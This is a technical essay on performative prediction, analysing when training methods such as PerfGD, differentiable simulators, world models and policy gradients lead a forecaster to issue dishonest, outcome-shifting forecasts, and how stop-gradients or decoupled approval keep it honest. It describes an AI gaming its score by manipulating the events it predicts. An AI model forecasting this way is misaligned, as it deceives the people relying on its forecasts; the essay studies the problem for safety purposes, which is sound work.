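Even a forecaster that has reached a good fixed point in training may be inaccurate for people outside its training sample, because they may respond differently to its predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the size of this error. In the paper's worst case, people in the sample act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Its example is a navigation app tested in San Francisco, where drivers behave as predicted, and then released to the whole Bay Area, where they don't. Training that ignores the forecasts' influence on outcomes doesn't protect against this error, because it fits the forecasts to the sample's response.

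Their limits get looser as a larger share of the sample reacts to the predictions, so a model that changes more of its data can learn less reliably from it. Retraining repeatedly on the same reacting sample loosens them further, in some conditions exponentially with the number of rounds. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with German employment records for 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 of whom had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to a model's predictions, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's average log loss on new people would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this, and the reactions of 3% of the sample account for the rest. An allowance of 0.3 is large, since always predicting 50% gives a log loss of about 0.69, but it is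 a worst-case figure and the actual gap could be much smaller. The theory also assumes a strongly convex loss and a smooth response, which excludes most neural networks and the hospital's threshold.

They advise deploying the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee. The later data are still useful for estimating how the population will respond to forecasts. A developer can also use that estimate to calculate the influence term that ordinary training leaves out.

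## Gradients that pass through a simulator or learned model of the world

Ordinary training leaves out the influence term because the software treats each recorded outcome as a constant. If the developers supply a formula for how the outcome depends on the forecast, the software can differentiate the whole path from forecast to outcome to score. The gradient then also includes the influence term, and training moves towards higher-scoring forecasts even when they are dishonest. The formula might come from past measurements, a fitted statistical model, a hand-built simulator or a neural network that has learned to predict consequences, and any errors in it make the influence term less accurate.

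### Measuring the response from past deployments

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, introduced a method called performative gradient descent, or PerfGD, which estimates the response while training is under way:

1. For the first few rounds, the developers deploy the model, collect outcomes and make ordinary gradient updates. They keep a record of each round's parameters and outcomes.
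2. In each later round, they deploy the current model and compute the ordinary gradient from the new outcomes.
3. They compare this round with recent ones and divide the change in outcomes by the change in parameters. This gives an estimated slope for the response.
4. They use the slope to calculate the influence term, add it to the ordinary gradient and update the model.

Suppose the start-up forecaster gives 80% to one group of companies and 90% to a similar group, and 70% and 75% of the rounds then close. Dividing the five-point difference in outcomes by the ten-point difference in forecasts gives the correct slope of 0.5. Real measurements are noisier. With 1,000 companies in each group, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising. If the two forecasts were only one point apart, the standard error would be about 2, and the estimate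 would be useless. Izzo and colleagues' error bound reflects the trade-off between small steps between deployments, which magnify the noise, and large steps, which average over any curvature in the response.

PerfGD provably gets close to a point where the full gradient is zero, for a model with one parameter and normally distributed data whose mean depends on that parameter. The experiments all use synthetic data. In one, a seller sets the prices of five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. Full retraining treats demand as fixed, so it keeps every price at the maximum. PerfGD follows the ordinary gradient for the first few rounds, then reverses direction and moves toward the prices that maximize revenue. In a simulated contest with spammers, its loss is about 9% lower than with ordinary gradient updates.

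Anticipating the response is good business for the seller. But the same calculation makes a forecaster overstate a start-up's chances, because the method improves whatever score the developers chose.

PerfGD needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be applied directly to large networks. A forecaster's developers could avoid this requirement if people react only to the published number, because the developers would then need to estimate only how outcomes respond to that number. Backpropagation could then carry the result through the network as usual.

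PerfGD also can't estimate the response if the model's parameters don't change. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, tested it on a problem where the ordinary gradient is zero at the starting point but the full gradient isn't. PerfGD stayed near the start because it had no past changes to estimate a slope from. A start-up forecaster that began training at exactly 60% would have the same difficulty, apart from random fluctuations. Hamaguchi and colleagues solve this by deploying slightly altered models, two for every parameter, before each update. Their method reached near-optimal results on this problem, but a network with a million parameters would need about two million deployments per update. They also describe a version that needs fewer deployments per update because it refreshes only part of the estimate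 at a time.

A different error arises when the public reacts slowly. If investors needed months to react to a forecast and the developers measured after a week, the developers would probably underestimate the slope. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends PerfGD to populations that adapt over time, where today's data depend on earlier models as well as the current one.

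### What a partly learned influence does to the forecast

An underestimated slope leads to a partly distorted forecast. Suppose the developers train the start-up forecaster on real outcomes but use an estimated slope b in the influence term, where the true value is 0.5. The average update is then proportional to

2(0.3 − 0.5p) + b(2p − 1) = (0.6 − b) − (1 − 2b)p

For b below 0.5, this is zero at

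p = (0.6 − b)/(1 − 2b)

and training settles there, or at 1.0 if the formula gives a larger number.

| Estimated slope b | Forecast | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | −0.233 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.225 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.200 |

As the learned slope approaches the true one, the distortion grows slowly at first and then quickly. A forecaster that has learned 40% of the true slope overstates the start-up's chances by about three points, but one that has learned 80% puts them at 100%. So a better model of the response can make the forecasts much less honest, and the developers might see little sign of this until the model is already quite good.

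Overestimates can make the result worse. With b = 0.8, the update is zero at a forecast of one third, but training moves the forecast away from that point on either side. A forecaster that starts above one third ends at 1.0, while one that starts below it ends at 0, where the expected score is −0.30, the worst available in this example.

### Fitting the whole response first

Developers can also learn how data respond to a deployed model before they optimise anything. The two-stage method in *Outside the Echo Chamber* first deploys randomly chosen models and fits a linear relationship between their parameters and the resulting data. It also collects baseline data under a model with all parameters set to zero, to show what happens without any influence. The second stage runs entirely in software, adding each candidate model's estimated influence to the baseline data and searching for the candidate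 with the lowest loss.

The two-stage method needs far less data than trial-and-error methods. In a simulation where loan applicants alter their details to look more creditworthy, it needed a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error method still hadn't fully converged after a million. When influence was strong, ordinary retraining stopped improving much after about 10,000 samples, but the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than under weak influence.

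The simulation's true response was a straight line, which is the most favourable case. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies the case where the fitted model has the wrong form, and proves that the loss in performance is at most twice the sum of two errors. One comes from limited data and, in a broad class of problems, shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The other comes from the model's wrong form, and more data does not remove it.

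Their simplest example is a coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast along a curve:

0.5 + μp + ηp²

The learner fits the straight line 0.5 + βp. If it tries forecasts evenly across the whole range, β approaches μ + 0.75η, and the forecast that looks best under the fitted line is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β). With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, β approaches 0.25 and the learner's forecast approaches 75%. Observing more coins does not correct this. Because the straight line is the wrong model, the learner ends up between the only honest forecast, about 65%, and full manipulation, which is the best-scoring forecast of 100%.

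Lin and Zrnic still recommend imperfect models, because the alternatives can be extremely slow. They compare their approach with an earlier method that assumes no particular form for the response. For a model with d parameters and n samples, that method's error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)). With ten parameters, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data, whereas halving the data-related error of a fitted model takes about four times as much. Researchers can also build a response model from assumptions about people's motives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of performative prediction, describes methods that estimate the costs and benefits people weigh when they react and derive the response from them.

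The two approaches can give different forecasts even when they use the same wrong slope. Suppose developers believe the start-up's response has a slope of 0.25 but know that 60% is the fixed point. If they optimise entirely within their model, the forecast is 65%. If they use the slope only for the influence term and keep training on real outcomes, as PerfGD does, the forecast is 70%. The real success rate rises faster with the forecast than their model predicts, so a higher forecast is penalised less on real outcomes than on simulated ones.

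### Simulators and learned world models

Some influence works through a chain of events. A forecast might persuade one investor, whose money persuades a second, whose interest attracts the press. A simulator can represent this as a rule that takes the current state of the world and an action and returns the next state. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes using a differentiable simulator, which also supplies the derivatives of this rule, to work backwards from the final reward to each earlier action. This procedure, called backpropagation, multiplies by the derivative of each step along the way.

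Robotics researchers use simulators that supply derivatives because the derivatives show directly how to improve an action, while ordinary reinforcement learning estimates this from the rewards of many trials. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several current examples, including Brax and MuJoCo, and builds a robot-arm task on another.

When nobody can write down the rules, a neural network can learn them from experience. A world model is a learned or programmed simulation of how the world responds to outputs. The best-known agents trained with learned world models are the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019 with *Dream to Control*. The first Dreamer used its world model to generate sequences of future events, predicted the reward in each, and backpropagated through the sequence to improve its actions. Dreamer 4, from 2025, and the final version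 of DreamerV3 also generate sequences, but they make actions more likely when those actions lead to better predicted results, without using the world model's derivatives. These agents still learn from the consequences of their actions, but they do so by comparing rewards, as in other reinforcement learning.

### When these gradients mislead

A perfect simulator can still produce the wrong gradient. Suppose a simulator of the start-up draws a random number between 0 and 1 and marks the round as closed if the number is below 0.3 + 0.5p. This reproduces the true response exactly, but a tiny change in the forecast almost never changes the result of a run, so the software calculates that the forecast has no influence. Only the accuracy term is left, and training settles at the honest 60%. To recover the influence term, the developers could have the simulator return the probability itself and average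 the score over both outcomes.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analysed this problem in physical systems, where collisions and friction cause sudden changes. They compared gradients calculated from a simulator's derivatives with gradients estimated only from the scores of randomly varied runs. Sudden jumps bias only the first kind. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes that kind correct on average, but a limited number of runs can still give the same error. If the start-up simulator used a ramp covering a thousandth of the range of random numbers, a batch of 100 runs would miss the ramp about 90% of the time. The gradient would then lack the influence term but look precise. When a run did land on the ramp, the gradient would be very large.

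In one experiment, a program learned to steer a paddle so that balls bounced to a target. The version trained with the simulator's derivatives still missed many balls, while the version trained only on scores for its attempts succeeded. On a task with friction, the derivatives gave faster progress at first, but performance soon collapsed because they did not indicate when an object was about to slide off a box.

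A similar problem arises with forecasts. In the intensive care example, the response jumps at the 70% threshold but is flat on both sides, so any slope the software can calculate is zero. Even with a perfect formula for the response, training that passes gradients through it would keep crossing the threshold, as ordinary training does.

Long chains of events cause noise as well as bias. Over 50 steps, a small disturbance grows about 9,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and almost disappears if each multiplies it by 0.8. Suh and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such growth with a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow quickly. As they simulated longer periods, gradients from the simulator's derivatives became noisier than gradients estimated from costs alone. Stiff contact between objects had a similar effect. The derivatives worked better when one block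 pushed another through a soft spring, but the cost-based method worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer.

Recent work suggests that noise is often the bigger obstacle in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed that sudden jumps cause bias. They then moved to three standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, hopping on one leg and walking on four. A method that mixed both kinds of gradient and gave less weight to the noisier one performed very well without needing to detect jumps, even when they made ground contact 10 or 50 times stiffer in the hopping and walking tasks. Developers can reduce noise with more samples or better averaging, so noise in a forecaster's influence term offers only weak protection against manipulation.

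All these experiments involve physical motion. Gradients through a model of public reactions to forecasts would probably run into similar difficulties, since people often act only once some threshold is passed and copy one another over many steps. But a statistical model of average behaviour across a large population could be smooth enough for its gradients to work well.

Errors in a learned model are harder to deal with, because optimisation can lead straight to them. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, tested world models trained on recorded movements. For a movement and its real result, they searched for a nearby movement that the model rated as a better way to achieve that result. They found such alternatives, but in the physics simulator these ended further from that result. Penalising the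 model for preferring these alternatives raised one system's success rate from 82% to 96% on a strict navigation test, and from 66% to 71% on a simulated arm.

A forecaster could make the same mistake. Suppose its developers fit a line to the start-up response using forecasts between 50% and 70%, and the line is accurate in that range. Optimising through the line leads to a forecast of 100%, with an expected score of −0.20 according to the line. But if investors distrust such extreme forecasts, the actual chance at 100% might be only 70%, which gives an expected score of −0.30. That is worse than the −0.24 the forecaster would have expected from an honest forecast. PerfGD is less prone to this error because it keeps measuring the response near the current forecast, whereas a model fitted once stays wrong until somebody collects new data.

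### Predicting consequences without optimising them

A system can have an accurate model of its own influence and still forecast honestly. Treutlein and Hudson illustrate this with a hypothetical two-part forecaster. One part predicts how likely the event is, given the forecast. The other chooses the forecast that would score best if that probability were fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the two can settle only at a fixed point, which for the start-up is 60%.

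If the second part instead accounts for how the first will respond to each possible forecast, it chooses 100%. Both versions have the same knowledge of the world. In training code, the difference between them can be a single stop-gradient instruction, such as "detach" or "stop_gradient" in common machine-learning tools.

Training in a simulator isn't enough to bring the influence term back. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate the public's response can run any number of rounds of deployment and retraining without affecting the real world. If each round treats the simulated outcomes as fixed data, the start-up forecaster still settles at 60%. Training on old records doesn't bring the influence term back either. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained this way might learn how the world works and match its forecasts to its beliefs.

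But how a system uses its world model after training also matters. The systems Wang and colleagues tested choose actions by generating many candidates, predicting the result of each with a frozen world model, and concentrating the search around the best ones. If developers built a forecaster that searched this way for the forecast with the highest predicted score, it could settle on 100% for the start-up even though no gradient had ever passed through its model of the investors.

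## When reinforcement learning provably reaches the best-scoring policy

Developers can restore the influence term with policy gradients, which don't require a model of how people respond to forecasts. The network only has to try different forecasts and receive a score for each. The average update pushes it towards higher-scoring forecasts, and researchers have proved that some simple learners eventually reach the best-scoring one. Large networks violate most of the assumptions behind these proofs. The proofs also don't cover cases where people respond to a forecaster's general habits instead of the particular forecast it issues. In those cases, the same training can produce honest forecasts.

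### The policy-gradient update

Suppose the network gives each possible forecast p a probability π(p), and the software draws one at random to publish. Let R(p) be the average score that a forecast earns with its influence included:

R(p) = f(p) × S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) × S(p, 0)

The expected score is the sum of π(p) × R(p) over all forecasts. Changing a parameter θ changes how often the network makes each forecast, but not how much a given forecast earns. So the expected score changes at the rate

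Σ R(p) × dπ(p)/dθ

The developers don't know R(p), but they can estimate this sum by sampling. Because dπ(p)/dθ equals π(p) × d log π(p)/dθ, the sum is the same as

Σ π(p) × R(p) × d log π(p)/dθ

This is the average, over the forecasts the network makes, of the score multiplied by d log π(p)/dθ. For each update, the software draws a forecast, waits for the outcome, multiplies the score by this derivative and moves θ by a small multiple of the result. Researchers call this method REINFORCE. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of PPO and GRPO, two standard methods for training language models.

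The software doesn't need f as an input, because readers have already reacted to the forecast by the time it is scored, and the score reflects their reaction. Ordinary training holds the outcome fixed and calculates how the score would change if the forecast were slightly different, whereas REINFORCE compares the scores of different forecasts, each with the outcomes it helped to produce.

In the start-up example, R(p) = −0.30 + 0.1p. Suppose the network draws its forecasts from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts m. The derivative d log π(p)/dm is (p − m)/σ², and the average update is 0.1 for any m and σ, as long as forecasts rarely hit the limits at 0 and 1. This update is the sum of the accuracy and influence terms, so training raises the mean towards 1.0. Around a mean of 0.6, forecasts of 0.7 score −0.23 on average and forecasts of 0.5 score −0.25.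 Because Brier scores are never positive, each sampled forecast moves the mean away from itself, but the lower forecast moves it slightly further, so the mean rises on average.

This push is weak compared with the noise in the scores. A single forecast of 0.7 scores either −0.09 or −0.49, and it takes about 360 such forecasts to bring the standard error of their average score down to 0.01, half the difference between the two forecasts' average scores.

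The update does not favour dishonesty in itself. If the start-up's chance were 60% regardless of the forecast, the average update would be 2(0.6 − m), and training would settle at 0.6.

### Convergence with exact gradients

An update that points uphill on average doesn't always lead to the top. Most convergence theorems concern a simplified learner with a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. A state is the situation in which the learner chooses, such as the question it has to answer. A softmax policy turns the numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. With a single state, each update changes the number for action a by

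η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the step size, r(a) is the action's average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the current policy. Actions that beat the average become more likely, but the change is proportional to how often the learner already takes them.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this kind of training reaches the best policy even in problems with many states. They assume small steps, exact gradients without sampling noise, and training episodes that can begin in any state. The result holds only in the limit of infinitely many updates and doesn't establish how quickly training approaches the best policy.

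Adding a penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero also makes it possible to bound the number of updates. The bound grows with the square of the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time a best policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If a best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where one in 1,000 training episodes begins, the coefficient is at least 100.

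These methods can't avoid some dependence on coverage. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every episode starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. If the policy chooses the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of about 100 states, the gradient is at most about a trillionth, even though the policy is far from optimal. A forecaster that answers unrelated questions one at a time doesn't face such a chain, but one that must build up investors' trust over many forecasts might.

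Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, in the tabular case with exact gradients, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward is at most a constant divided by t after t updates. If there is one state and the policy starts with K equally likely actions, the gap is at most 5K²/t. For a start-up forecaster that can announce any whole percentage, this guarantees an expected score within 0.01 of the best after about 5 million updates. Actual training can be much faster. If the forecaster can announce only 60% or 100% and starts at even odds, it needs about 3,400 exact updates to choose 100% 99% of the time, whereas the theorem guarantees this only after 50,000.

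From other starting points, the constant is 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action reaches at any time during training, so the constant can be enormous. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions per state in which training takes longer than exponential time, even with exact gradients and a uniform start over states and actions. The important states form a chain, and each takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number of updates needed by the state two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least roughly 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

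A variant called the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the gradients are exact, the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the success of PPO, which builds on the same idea.

### Sampled gradients and shared parameters

In practice, developers estimate gradients from a limited number of outcomes, which can change how methods rank. *Small steps no more* (2025) explains that the natural policy gradient with sampled actions and constant steps can commit to a bad action before it has tried the alternatives enough. Plain REINFORCE avoids this because its updates shrink as any one action becomes much more likely than the others. The paper proves that, with one state and finitely many actions whose average rewards all differ, REINFORCE reaches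 the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size.

That guarantee again holds only as the number of updates goes to infinity. In the paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million updates, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Another run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered.

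Tabular policies also avoid a problem found in every neural network, where changing one parameter affects many outputs. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, studied a simple version in which a fixed list of features describes each action and training adjusts only the weight on each feature, much like training only the last layer of a network. In one example, three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4, and the features can represent these rewards exactly, yet training from some starting points never reaches the best action. Adjusting the weights to favour the second-best action over the worst also makes the best action less likely relative to the worst. Lin and colleagues prove convergence with both exact and sampled gradients when the features rule out such conflicts, but a trained network's features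 aren't guaranteed to do so.

The bank-run example shows how shared parameters could keep a forecaster from reaching the best-scoring forecast. A tabular softmax policy over whole percentages would eventually announce that a run is certain. A network that starts at 10%, draws forecasts from a narrow bell curve and can adjust only the curve's mean would instead get stuck near 3%, like any forecaster that makes only small improvements.

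Policy gradients can get stuck in the same way on longer tasks. In an example from *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), they can stop at a policy that always takes the left-hand path across a small grid, although the right-hand path reduces the total penalty about four times as much. The right-hand path starts with a small penalty, and only a learner that looks four steps ahead can discover that it is better overall.

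### Language models

Developers usually start reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model, the base model, which already gives good answers some of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that convergence can still be slow. They construct a one-prompt problem in which the base model needs at most six tries on average to produce a best response. REINFORCE can still need exponentially many updates, even with exact gradients and a tabular policy, because the probability of the best response first falls almost to zero while the average reward rises.

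An example from Mei and colleagues shows how this can start. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy takes them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Under the update rule above, the number for the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as the number for the best one, because the policy takes it more often. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9 and the best action gains very little from each update.

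Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, but Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse. They propose measuring the penalty from the most recent policy instead, and resetting that reference repeatedly during training. They prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets reach near-optimal policies, and that the amount of training needed depends on how often the base model finds a best response. The proof covers networks in which only the last layer is trained.

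In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) likewise train only the last layer and assume that each prompt has one correct response. They find that policy gradients are efficient when the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing that response. When it doesn't, the number of scored attempts needed can grow exponentially with the response's length.

| Result | Policy | Gradients | Coverage and other conditions | Conclusion |
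|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Tabular | Exact | Training can start in every state | Best policy in the limit |
| Mei and colleagues | Tabular | Exact | Training can start in every state | Gap shrinks as 1/t, with a constant that may be huge |
| Li and colleagues | Tabular | Exact | Uniform start | More than exponential time in some problems |
| *Small steps no more* | Tabular, one state | Sampled | Finitely many actions with distinct rewards | Best action in the limit |
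| Lin and colleagues | Fixed features, one state | Exact or sampled | Features don't create conflicts | Best action in the limit |
| Huang and colleagues, on REINFORCE | Tabular, one prompt | Exact | Base model often finds a best response | Exponential time in some problems |

Large language models violate most of these conditions. Their policies can't be tabular, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10^50 texts of ten tokens. Their gradients come from samples, all their layers learn together, and training can visit only a tiny share of possible texts. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes in its convergence analysis that every token keeps a probability of at least 1/C in every context that arises in training. With 100,000 tokens, C must be at least 100,000, and it would have to be much larger for a real model, which gives many tokens far less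 than an equal share.

Developers also often save time by reusing responses from an older copy of the model, but REINFORCE assumes that the current policy produced them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that plain REINFORCE can then converge to the wrong policy. Suppose a tabular start-up forecaster keeps learning from old forecasts, where the older copy announced a 100% chance 5% of the time, an 80% chance 45% of the time and a 0% chance 50% of the time. If the software subtracts the average score, as GRPO does, the forecaster ends up always announcing 80%. A forecast of 100% scores better, but it is too rare in the old data for its updates to have the largest total effect.

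The penalty for leaving the base model changes which policy is optimal, as well as how training gets there. Suppose the base model announces 60% a thousand times for every time it announces 100%, and the developers give the penalty a weight of 0.01. The policy that maximises score minus penalty multiplies the odds of 100% against 60% by e^(0.04/0.01), or about 55, where 0.04 is the difference in score between the two forecasts. Even perfect training would then produce a policy that announces 100%, the best-scoring forecast, only about 5% of the time.

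### Learning the value of each forecast

Value-based learning, the other main branch of reinforcement learning, estimates the reward for each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a learner would also find the score-maximising forecast. If it tries every forecast often enough, its estimate for each p approaches R(p), which includes the forecast's influence. In the start-up example, its estimates approach −0.24 for 60% and −0.20 for 100%, so it chooses 100%.

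This argument assumes that the outcome depends only on the forecast issued. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied the case where it depends on the whole policy. In their example, a company lets its self-driving cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and finds that careful driving works better. But if the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in, and the advantage shrinks. The experiment couldn't reveal this because other drivers didn't know which style a car was using that day.

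The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. In the version Bell and colleagues use, x is the probability that the policy takes one box. Taking one box pays 10x on average, and taking both pays 10x + 5. For any given policy, taking both therefore pays 5 more, but the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5x, which is highest when it always takes one box. A value-based learner that keeps trying both options learns to take both boxes and earns 5, when always taking one box would earn 10.

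Bell and colleagues study learners whose value estimates become accurate whenever their policy converges, and which increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given the response the policy provokes. A learner that stops trying alternatives can also converge to policies that aren't ratifiable. For example, it could keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

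Sometimes the policy doesn't converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one that the traveller's policy favours. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't produce this mixture, so its policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where even learners that mix their actions more smoothly fail to converge.

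Under a strictly proper score, a ratifiable forecaster is an honest one. Suppose the start-up forecaster's reports stay sealed until the funding round is over, but investors know what it usually says, so the start-up's chance is 0.3 + 0.5m, where m is the average forecast. A forecaster that always says 100% gives the start-up an 80% chance. If it tries 80% once, the investors don't notice and the chance stays at 80%, so the trial scores better. The forecaster therefore learns to give lower forecasts, the investors adjust, and this continues until both the forecast and the chance are 60%. If investors instead read each forecast before acting, the same trial lowers both the chance and the score, so the forecaster goes back to 100%.

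Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, but the result here follows from the derivation above, which assumed that R(p) stays the same when θ changes. If investors respond to the policy, R(p) changes too, and REINFORCE leaves that change out. With the sealed reports, the average update to m is 2(0.3 − 0.5m), which is just the accuracy term, and training settles at 60%. If investors respond partly to the forecast and partly to the forecaster's habits, the update includes only the forecast's influence. With a slope of 0.3 for the forecast and 0.2 for the habit, training settles at 75%.

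Developers could use this effect deliberately. Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2020. In forecasting, the network would draw two forecasts independently, and the developers would publish one and score the other. The scored forecast has no influence on the outcome, so policy gradients lead the network to forecast 60% even though the public reacts to every published forecast.

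A learner that assigns values to whole policies can find the best policy even when outcomes depend on the learner's habits, because it follows each policy long enough to measure how the world responds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that evaluates policies more directly, for small problems including Newcomb's problem.

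### What the theorems imply for a finite run

The policy-gradient formula requires much weaker assumptions than the convergence theorems. It holds for a neural network of any size, provided that the current policy produced the samples and that outcomes depend only on the forecasts issued. So if a large network forecasts 60% for the start-up and tries forecasts above and below that, the average update favours the higher ones. The formula gives only the average next update, not where training will end.

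The convergence theorems establish which policy training eventually reaches, for learners that meet their conditions. They show that the incentive to manipulate is "revealed" in Krueger and colleagues' sense, since that definition allows unlimited capacity and experience. They don't show that a network will pursue the incentive within the number of updates its developers can run, and this gap matters for Alex Turner's argument that trained systems need not seek reward. An honest forecaster at the end of a run doesn't show that the method is safe either, because training may have been too short. To predict what a particular run will produce, developers also need to know how often the network tries the forecasts that score better.

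## Exploration: whether a learner ever tries the forecasts that shift outcomes

Policy-gradient training can reinforce a manipulative forecast only after the network has issued it and received a score. A start-up forecaster that always outputs 60% will never learn to output 100%, however long it trains, even though 100% scores better. To learn this, it must explore by sometimes trying outputs other than the ones it currently favours.

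*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) shows how training stalls without exploration. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so if every sampled answer to a question fails and scores 0, that question contributes nothing to the update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the average update nearly vanishes whenever rewards barely vary across a model's answers, even if all the answers are far from the best. So a poor score doesn't in itself make a network try different answers.

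### How quickly a rare forecast spreads

Suppose the start-up forecaster can announce only 60% or 100%, with expected scores of −0.24 and −0.20, and initially announces 100% with probability e. Under the softmax update rule that Mei and colleagues analysed, the adjustable number for 100%, called its logit, rises on average by

η × 0.04e(1 − e)

where η is the step size. Count one update with a step size of 1, or ten with a step size of 0.1, as one unit of training. When e is small, the logit rises by about 0.04e per unit. The logit for 60% falls by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by 0.08e. Widening the gap slightly raises e by the same fraction of its current value, which means that e itself grows by only about 0.08e² per unit. It therefore takes roughly 1/(0.08e) units for 100% to become a common forecast.

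| Initial probability of forecasting 100% | Units of training, by the approximation | Units needed to reach 50%, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 166 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 1,350 |
| 0.01% | 125,000 | 125,200 |

In the last row, raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.1% takes about 90% of the time. The scores would show a long plateau and then a fairly sudden change.

These figures assume exact gradients, and learning from samples is harder. At a probability of 0.01%, a system that asks 500 questions an evening, as FutureWorld does, would forecast 100% about once every 20 evenings, even if every question were like the start-up one. Single results are also noisy. Bringing the standard error of the average score for 100% forecasts down to 0.02, half the difference between the two options, takes about 400 of them, and so about 4 million forecasts in all. Early failures can make the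 forecast even rarer. If the software subtracts the average score and uses a step size of 0.4, one failed round cuts the probability of forecasting 100% almost in half, while one success raises it by about a fifth.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of the starting probability directly. They rewarded language models for producing a particular film quotation. One model went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, but when they first fine-tuned it to start at 14%, it reached 98.7%. Models that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples didn't learn it.

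### Small nudges and long plans

The two-option forecaster has to jump from 60% to 100%, but a network that can announce any probability needs no such jump if its influence is smooth. As with the bell-curve forecaster earlier, small variations around 60% are enough for training to raise the typical forecast, and later forecasts then vary around the new level. Less variation means slower learning. The average update is as large as its standard error after about 100 forecasts if their standard deviation is ten points, and after about 10,000 if it is one point. But the upward shift can begin before the network has ever announced 100%, so a lack of exploration gives little protection against this kind of manipulation.

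Other kinds of influence produce a gain only if a whole plan succeeds. Suppose investors ignore any single forecast but buy in large numbers if the forecast rises for ten weeks running, and the network has a 10% chance of forecasting the required rise each week. It then completes the plan once in 10 billion attempts on average. With the same gain of 0.04, escape would take about 125 billion units of training. Even if the plan made the outcome certain, the gain would be 0.24 and escape would be only six times as fast. If each weekly rise instead attracted some of the investors and produced a tenth of the gain, the network could learn all ten rises separately, in about 1,700 units.

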